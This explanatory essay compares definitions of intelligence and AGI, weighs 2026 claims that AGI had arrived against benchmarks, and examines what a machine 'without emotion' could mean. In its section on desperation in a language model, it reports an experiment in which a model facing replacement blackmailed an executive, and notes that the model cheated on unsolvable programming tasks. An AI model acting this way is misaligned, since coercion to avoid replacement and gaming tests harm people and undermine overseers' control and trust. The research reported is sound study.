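To find K for an environment, one could try every program in order of length and stop at the first that describes it correctly. But some programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A short program that has been running for a year might be about to produce the right description, or it might never stop. So people can keep finding shorter descriptions, but in general they can't be sure they have found the shortest.

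In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that a practical test is hard to build because K, the Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating random programs, running the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting each result by the program's length. One could also replace K with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length.

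To defend a definition that nobody can compute, they compare it with the mathematical definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although any real test can look for only some patterns. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, a company could build a system that passes a fixed list of exams without being intelligent.

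The choice of programming language is a more serious difficulty, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of the translator. But even ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. If the three programs in the toy case took 1, 3 and 4 bits in a different language, the weights would become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist would still score 0.5, but the generalist would drop to about 0.41 and fall behind, although neither agent had changed.

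Somebody could even design a language in which a single symbol meant "chess", and Deep Blue would then rank much higher. Legg and Hutter would rule this out by allowing only simple languages. They expect the choice among those to matter little for very capable agents, but admit they have no elegant solution.

### Skill compared with preparation

Chollet's complaint about ordinary tests is that developers can buy skill. They can write their own knowledge of a task into the system, or they can train it on more and more examples. Either may produce a champion that is helpless when the task changes. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it started with and what it has experienced into new skills. For each task, his formula is roughly

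value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls its scope. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system already contained before training. Experience is the relevant new information that it received during training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and is the share of a good solution that one still couldn't work out from the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples. All three depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly either.

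Suppose two learners reach the same skill on the same task, with the same generalisation difficulty, and both have priors of 0.2. The first needed 0.2 of experience and the second needed 0.6. The denominator, priors plus experience, is 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. A system that contained the full solution from the start would face no generalisation difficulty and would score zero, however well it performed.

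Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. They wanted a single scale for flies, people and machines that didn't depend on human interests. He thinks intelligence makes sense only relative to some range of tasks, and proposes the human range because it is the one we care about and know how to test.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. A surgeon who learned slowly but became superb after thirty years would score low on Chollet's formula, though most patients would choose her over a quick student. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research, not as the only true one, and patients choosing a surgeon have a different purpose.

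### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the first of the tests now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows an average of just over three pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by an unstated rule, such as "complete the symmetrical pattern" or "slide the red shape until it touches the blue one". The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has three attempts to draw the second exactly, including choosing its size.

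The design of the puzzles follows the definition closely. Each puzzle gives only a handful of examples, which limits experience. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. To keep priors comparable between people and machines, the puzzles use no words or school knowledge. They assume only what psychologists think humans have from birth or soon after: a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

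The test limits how many examples a system sees of each puzzle, but it can't limit what the system saw before the test, and developers can make up thousands of similar puzzles for practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a benchmark of this kind may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles but keeps the same format, so the same objection applies.

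ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people, which discourages trying everything until something works. If people finish a level in 20 actions and a system needs 80, the system gets only partial credit.

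Counting actions is a practical substitute for measuring experience, since each action gives the player a chance to learn something. The count leaves out training before the game and computation between moves. The format also resembles Legg and Hutter's exchange of actions and observations. They had criticised ordinary intelligence tests as static, because they measure what someone can already do and not how that person adapts to feedback. But they also warned that when test-takers have to discover the goal, the result mixes the ability to work out the task with the ability to do it. Both abilities would be worth testing in a machine that might have to fix a failing school.

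The history teacher who can't retain a new fact for more than a few minutes might do well on Chollet's original puzzles, because she can solve each one in a single sitting with all the examples in front of her. She would struggle with a long game whose later levels depended on rules she had discovered earlier. So the original puzzles can measure how quickly someone learns, but not whether they retain what they learned.

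### Whether any intelligence is general

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural" and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the rapid changes in their minds that make this possible also make them poor long-term planners.

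Mathematics seems to support her. The no-free-lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready shows that any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally. Prediction has a similar limit. Suppose a machine that prints only 0s and 1s has printed 000, and somebody has to guess the next digit. Of the sixteen possible four-digit strings, only 0000 and 0001 begin that way. If all sixteen are equally likely, a guess of 0 is as likely to be right as a guess of 1. Nobody can do better without assuming that some strings are more likely than others.

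In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use this theorem to argue for abandoning AGI as a goal. They write that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is brilliant by human standards but plays much worse than programs that are no longer especially hard to write. They also argue that if a system had to spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task would get none.

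The Carlsen example shows that the human level at chess is low compared with what is possible, but not that human abilities are narrow, since someone can be mediocre at many things. Chollet has better evidence about breadth. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look almost the same when written down, but only the first resembles what our ancestors had to do to get home.

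Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis and Musk consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This answer seems right, because almost any computer would also look general with unlimited time and memory.

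A better reply is that generality is a matter of degree and should be measured over the environments that actually occur. The theorem weights all possible problems equally, and nearly all of them are patternless noise that nobody will ever face. Legg and Hutter reject the theorem as an objection to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. Chollet adds that the laws of physics make our universe a rather special environment. In a world where things often stay as they were, an agent that expects them to stay the same will do better on many different tasks than one that doesn't.

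Chollet compares general intelligence with physical fitness. No human body can survive unprotected on Venus, but it is still useful to say one person is fitter than another, because someone who runs well will often swim and climb well too. Similarly, a person is more general than Deep Blue and less general than some possible machine, and general intelligence does not have to be unlimited. The argument about energy is also much weaker under this definition, because a learner needs to spend effort only on the tasks that come up, and what it learns from one can help with the next.

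Even on this reply, "general" is a slightly misleading word, and Goldfeder and colleagues think that matters because it names the goal of a whole field. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning intelligence that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also do tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's approach. They also expect specialised systems to do better than broad ones.

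The new name doesn't remove the old difficulties. Somebody must still decide which tasks are important, just as somebody must decide what OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" includes. Most people would also consider a system very general if it could learn surgery, plumbing and contract law better than any human. If the idea is instead to have a separate specialist for each field, it raises Drexler's question again of whether a collection of services can do the work of one broad agent.

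### AlphaZero and a model that has memorised every exam

AlphaZero's trained chess network scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure for the same reason as Deep Blue. Its training method applies more broadly, but the measure can't easily reflect that breadth, because the method needs a simulator and agents in their set-up receive only observations and rewards.

Chollet's definition distinguishes the training method from the trained network that plays the game. He would call the network a skill program, which has skill but no intelligence. The method is the part that learns, but it needs millions of practice games, and the definition rates a system as less intelligent the more experience it needs to gain a skill. In 2019 Chollet knew of no use for the method outside board games. DeepMind has since adapted it to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, so its scope was somewhat wider than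 it seemed.

Chollet's formula gives a stranger result when applied strictly. It counts information but ignores computing time, so the shortest perfect chess program is little more than the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation, even though it would take impractically long to choose a move. AlphaZero's method includes the rules from the start, so it already contains nearly the whole solution and gets almost no credit for learning to play. The formula would give equally little credit to someone who has just read the rulebook and goes on to become a grandmaster. Chollet mentions that one could add a term for efficient computation, and the formula seems to need one to handle chess.

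Definitions based on learning also have to classify the network once training has finished. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines learning efficiency as the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates. A system that has stopped learning therefore has a current efficiency of zero. Its intelligence is not zero on the paper's account, which separately measures what the system has already acquired. This seems a sensible way to describe a frozen AlphaZero, which can beat every human at chess but no longer learns.

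A model that had memorised perfect answers to every exam ever set, and could do nothing else, would look far broader than AlphaZero because it would cover medicine, law and Portuguese. Chollet would still score it close to zero, because its preparation already contains all the answers. Legg and Hutter would also score it low, because it succeeds only at past exams. They would accept a system that looks up its answers, even an impossibly large table, as highly intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments.

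*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of the same concept. Under this definition, a system that relies on memory can still be intelligent, and so can a frozen language model that cannot learn, as long as its output fits the concept. Ng treats the speed of learning as a separate quality. His definition suits someone who needs correct answers to familiar questions and doesn't care how the system produces them.

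The score misleads people when they interpret it as they would a person's. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that standard exams can't distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly, so a machine may not be able to do what a person with the same score could. A more revealing test would be to give the memoriser a tax law that parliament passed last week and ask what a particular client now owes. A competent accountant could work out the amount from the law, but the memoriser would have no stored answer to look up.

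## Whether the AI systems of 2026 are narrow or general

Researchers had not agreed on any of these definitions by September 2026, when two of the industry's best-known people suggested that AGI had arrived. On 3 September OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people could reasonably feel "we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, as Information Age noted in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), so both men had a commercial interest in the claim.

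### Announcements without a test

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on AGI, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Sam Altman had recently dismissed it as an "irrelevant marketing term".

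Within hours, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus judged the claim by ten difficult tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Both men regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Around the time of Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them, according to a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. The consultancy Forrester objects, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that Marcus had already helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The second objection is fair, because Marcus criticised Huang for giving no definition and should probably have used the one he helped to write.

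The AGI Society found no generally accepted test, so it compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed. For some of the older ones, including Turing's game, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra only helped put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

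The same caution applies to everything since. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Both are among the strongest systems available, but many of the most informative results come from their predecessors.

### Unfamiliar games

For anyone who defines intelligence by learning, Astra's most important result is on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the September model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

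The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. During the game, it carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. When ARC Prize set Astra to low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard score therefore seems to depend heavily on how well Astra takes notes.

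The Standard harness puts the model in roughly the position of the history teacher with amnesia and a notebook. The people who played the same games could remember their thinking from a minute earlier, so 99.9 per cent is arguably the fairer score to compare with theirs, though 62.7 per cent is fairer for comparing the model with other companies' models. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

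ARC Prize based its human baseline on tests of about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This makes it slightly demanding, because it excludes players who got stuck. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

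The foundation nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming" that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are a small sample of those skills, and they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the task of improving a failing school. The score also does not account for Astra's earlier training. Even so, Astra learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, which makes it hard to call narrow.

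### Mathematics and week-long tasks

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. The AGI Society gives the score as 97.6 per cent. The research organisation Epoch AI had corrected the set in June 2026, leaving 43 problems, so Astra missed about one.

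A more impressive result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

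Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he, like Huang, presented no specific evidence and didn't say which model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. One reader quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026) pointed out that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. LeCun's objection has little force against definitions that leave out physical work. It is stronger under Chollet's definition, because the teenager learns without the billions of hours of driving data that carmakers have.

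METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how much work a system can do unaided, which results on single problems don't show. Its measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

For much of 2026, nobody could reliably measure the time horizons of the best models. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them must have a longer horizon, but the tasks can't show how much longer. Adding harder tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take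 over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR extended the range on 20 November in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new figures are less certain than the old ones because METR had to estimate how long people would need for the added tasks.

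The update also included work that no program can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training probably explains part of this gap, because developers can automatically reward a model for answers that a program can check, but not so easily for its choice of a research question. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

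### Jagged profiles

The strongest AI systems of 2026 all seem to have jagged profiles, meaning that their abilities are far above the human level in some areas and below it in others. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He counts an AI as an AGI if it is "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

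Mollick gave Fable varied tasks. Working without public instructions, it turned a small keyboard with coloured lights into a games console. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects were getting money. To write the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the company.

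Mollick also asked Fable for original research. Fable found that when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17 per cent without a matching rise in later business activity. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. It was 182 pages long, because Fable added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Fable also didn't preregister the study (publish the plan before seeing the results), although he had asked it to. When he asked for an enjoyable website about a poetry course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and Fable didn't identify the problem until he complained.

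Unlike Deep Blue, Fable produced some creditable work in every field Mollick tried. Where its work in economics and poetry fell short, it had misjudged what would make the result good. Mowshowitz described a similar pattern in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Two reviewers' impressions are weak evidence, but more systematic trials point to the same pattern.

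*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is only one employer, and its jobs are unusually analytical, but such jobs ought to suit a language model.

The Remote Labor Index covers more trades. It consists of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects. The best score when the index first appeared was 2.5 per cent. The rise is steep, but the model still fell short on about five projects out of six, too many for a freelancer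 to keep clients.

Computer use falls in between. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, taking about 40 minutes per task. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 per cent on a later version, OSWorld 2.1. But it scored 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 per cent. All these figures come from companies that sell the models.

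Systems that can finish a week's work in METR's tests often fail at paid jobs, partly because test designers prefer tasks with a clear measure of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records from inside OpenAI and Google show the models managing much shorter tasks in real research than the charts suggest, because the work is messier. METR has acknowledged the gap and is trying to close it. For now, its time horizon is best read as a measure of well-specified work, and most people's jobs include a good deal of work that isn't well specified.

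### The argument that human-level AI is already here

The most prominent academic case for calling these systems AGI appeared seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that language models already qualified by reasonable standards. Their main argument is that machines should be judged as people are. We call people generally intelligent based on what they say and do, even though no one knows everything or can do every job. Almost no human would meet a standard that demanded perfection or revolutionary discoveries.

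Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, about the level of the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argue that models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third.

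Several philosophers who discussed the comment on the website Daily Nous, under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, were unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but then dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. That complaint is hard to make while using a definition that compares machines with humans. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues had already argued that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if its answers were accurate, even though it spoke only when asked. This seems right about intelligence, but such an oracle would not meet OpenAI's definition, which requires a highly autonomous system.

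The comparison with individual people also leaves out the ability to learn. A solicitor who can't fit a boiler could learn to, and that ability is part of what we mean by general intelligence. Her gaps reflect how she has spent her time. A model's gaps may also be things it could learn, or they may be permanent, and a list of its successes doesn't show which. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which came later, are better evidence for the conclusion than olympiad medals because they show learning directly.

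Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that benchmark scores are poor evidence of flexibility because developers train models on material close to the tests. They also describe an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. That difference would matter to an employer because it would show up in unusual situations.

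Some of their other evidence is outdated. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks, and they played down proofs of open problems partly because some of those problems were merely obscure, which is not true of the Riemann hypothesis. Their estimates of how little office work AI can do rest partly on studies from 2023, although the more recent Remote Labor Index supports a similar conclusion.

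### Whether a system that predicts text must be narrow

People often argue that a language model is inherently narrow AI because its only task is to predict the next word, just as a chess program's only task is to choose chess moves.

The argument rests on a confusion between what developers train a system to do and what it becomes able to do. Suppose the training data includes a builder's invoice, and the network has to predict the first digit of the total. A network that can add up the items will put nearly all the probability on the right digit, while one that has learned only which characters tend to follow the word "total" will spread the probability over several. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction, so it favours arithmetic even though arithmetic is not part of the objective. Similarly, a network that can apply the law can more easily predict the end of a legal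 judgment.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which he considers general even though they were barely articulate. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it brings much broader ability. Agüera y Arcas accepts that language is more separate from other abilities in people, since someone who loses speech through brain damage may still play chess or compose music, but he says language models have no such division.

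His conclusion is stronger than the invoice example supports. A network can improve its predictions by memorising common sums or estimating roughly, and GPT-3 still got most five-digit additions wrong after training on an enormous amount of text. The prediction objective makes broad competence possible but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers have to test the finished model for it. The same would be true of a model with a more ambitious objective.

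Models are also no longer trained only to predict tokens. Developers also reinforce attempts that pass a test, so a model is rewarded for writing a program that works, whether or not a human would have written it. The model still produces its output one token at a time, but this does not make its abilities narrow, just as being able to communicate only by typing would not make a person's abilities narrow.

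Vannacci (2026) offers a subtler version of the argument in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He writes that we don't fully understand how human minds work, but we do know that language models work by statistical prediction. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour, so we don't need to attribute intelligence to them. He would accept that a system is AGI only on evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain what it does.

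By that standard, a machine would oddly count as less intelligent the better engineers understood it, and one they understood completely could never qualify, even if it ran hospitals well. We also know much less about these systems than Vannacci suggests. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. We can't predict from the training rule whether a model will cope with last week's tax law, just as we can't predict from how AlphaZero learns how strong its next move will be.

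The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different objection on Daily Nous. He wrote that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. We therefore need to know how a system produces its answers before we can infer that it is intelligent. This is a good reason not to define intelligence by behaviour, and it matters to anyone asking whether a machine has a mind. But a table that gave good answers about plumbing, contract law and poetry would still be broad rather than narrow, even if it understood nothing. Whether a language model understands anything is closer to Searle's question about strong AI, and a person can answer no and still accept that the model is general.

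### The definitions applied

On this evidence, the strongest systems are not narrow AI in the ordinary sense, since they do many kinds of work without having been built for each one. Whether they are AGI depends on the definition, and for several definitions nobody has collected the necessary evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, have published no scores for late-2026 models. Fable 5.2 accepts text and images but no sound, so without extra tools it would score zero for auditory processing and at most 90 per cent in total.

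| Definition | Do the best systems of late 2026 meet it? | What evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI: competent only at the tasks it was built or trained for | No, they are too broad | Very little |
| Turing's imitation game | Probably, since GPT-4.5 did very well in 2025 | A trial with a late-2026 model |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous, better than humans at most economically valuable work | Apparently not; Fable 5 matched professionals on 15.8 per cent of freelance projects | Results for newer models on a fair sample of all paid work |
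| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues: the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Uncertain; well above it in mathematics, doubtful where work needs judgement | An agreed set of tasks, with scores from skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult in ten domains | Not Fable 5.2 on its own, which can't process sound | Scores for any model since GPT-5 |
| Burnell and colleagues: a profile of ten faculties | No pass mark to meet | A measured profile of any current system |
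| Legg and Hutter: success across all computable environments | No pass mark, and nobody can compute the score | A practical approximation, tried on both people and models |
| ARC Prize, following Chollet: any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it | Shown for small games only | Tests of learning in open-ended work that also count earlier training |
| Chen and colleagues: broad and competent, as individual people are | Yes, in their view | Evidence on whether a model's gaps are ones it could learn to fill |
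| Mollick: most experts' level at most intellectual work on a computer | Almost, in his view | Comparisons with experts across many fields, by more than one judge |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten set tasks | No; Marcus knew of no success on any by September | Trials of the November models |

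## What "without emotion" can mean

A machine "without emotion" might be one that feels nothing, never panics, speaks in a flat voice, can't tell when a customer is upset, or doesn't want anything. People who use the phrase rarely say which they mean. Some of these traits are easy to combine with human-level intelligence, and at least one is impossible to combine with it.

### What an emotion consists of

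The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes the parts of an episode of fear using the example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. The hiker judges that the bear is dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her jaw drops, she gets ready to run, and her attention narrows to the bear. Theorists widely agree that typical fear has these parts, but they disagree about which of them make it fear.

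One tradition defines emotion in terms of feeling. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of changes in our body, so we are afraid because we tremble, not the other way round. Another tradition defines emotion in terms of evaluation, so that fear involves seeing something as a danger and anger involves seeing it as a slight. Psychologists call this process appraisal. Magda Arnold proposed in 1960 that fear comes from appraising something as bad, not yet present and hard to avoid. A third tradition defines emotion in terms of motivation. John Dewey wrote in 1895 that when we call a man angry, we mainly mean that he has "assumed a readiness to act in certain ways". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the same three approaches, along with hybrid theories that combine them.

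Whether a machine has emotions depends on what emotions are. If they are feelings, a machine with no conscious experience has none, whatever it does. But the philosopher Andrea Scarantino identifies emotions with causes of action readiness, which a person may or may not feel. On his view, a machine that felt nothing might still be afraid.

### Five meanings and how to test for them

Felt emotion is emotion as conscious experience, such as the unpleasantness of the hiker's fear. There is no agreed test for it. We infer it in other people from what they tell us and from the similarity of their bodies and brains to ours. A language model has learned from a vast number of human descriptions of feelings, so it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it had feelings.

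A functional emotion is an internal state that has the effects of an emotion, such as shifting attention and priorities, whether or not it is felt. The hiker could attend to countless things on the path, but fear directs her attention to the bear. Researchers can test for a functional emotion by looking for a candidate state inside the system and checking that it arises in fitting situations. They can then artificially strengthen or weaken it and see whether behaviour changes across different tasks.

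Display is the expression of emotion in a face, a voice or words. Psychologists can test for it by asking observers which emotion they see. They have done this in dozens of countries with photographs of faces, usually offering a list of six to ten emotion words. Critics complained that the faces were often those of posing actors. Posing is a problem for research on natural expressions, but it also shows that people can display an emotion they don't have.

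Recognition is the ability to work out what someone else feels. The usual tests use pictures, recordings or short stories, and experts or theorists decide the correct answers in advance.

A system has goals or preferences, in a minimal sense, if it tends to bring about some outcomes rather than others. We can test for this by putting an obstacle in its way and seeing whether it reaches the same result by another route, or by offering it many choices and checking whether they form a consistent ranking. Goals are not emotions on most theories, but emotions depend on them. In Rainer Reisenzein's theory, a mechanism compares each new belief with a person's existing beliefs and desires. If you want a candidate to win but expect her to lose, news of her victory contradicts the belief, which you experience as surprise, and fulfils the desire, which you experience as pleasure. Someone who also expected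 her to lose but didn't care who won would feel only surprise.

### Desperation in a language model

The most detailed evidence of functional emotions in a machine comes from Anthropic's research on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity and averaged the recordings for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of each one, such as "afraid".

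To check that the patterns depended on meaning, they wrote a message in which a user says how many milligrams of Tylenol he has taken, and changed only the number. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. They also had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, raising one's score by 212 points would make the model choose it about 77 per cent of the time.

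In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the same research, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had evidence of an executive's affair. It used blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. On programming tasks with no honest solution, more "desperate" activity also led to more cheating. In some of these cases the model's written reasoning still read as composed and methodical, so a machine can have a functional emotion without displaying it.

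*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts? (2026)* objects that this method can't distinguish a representation of desperation from a representation of the situations that make people desperate, such as having few options and facing irreversible consequences. The objection is fair, but it matters less for functional emotion than it may seem. Appraisal theorists such as the psychologist Richard Lazarus think that emotions arise partly from how people assess their situation, including how well they can cope with it. Even if the "desperate" pattern is closer to an appraisal than to a whole emotion, it still changes the model's priorities.

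A bigger difference from human emotion is how long the states last. The hiker may stay jumpy for an hour after the bear has gone. The patterns in Claude track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, such as a character's emotions while the model writes a story. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent internal activity that corresponded to the assistant's own mood, although the model can look back at earlier text. *Functional Emotion Without Character (2026)* reasonably describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

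### From a thermostat to an apologetic chatbot

| Case | Felt emotion | Functional emotion | Display | Recognition | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost certainly not | No | No | No | Keeping a set temperature |
| Deep Blue | Almost certainly not | Barely | No | No | Winning at chess |
| Person with blunted affect | Yes | Yes | Little | Varies | Yes |
| Data, from *Star Trek* | No, according to the story | Apparently | Little | Partly | Yes |
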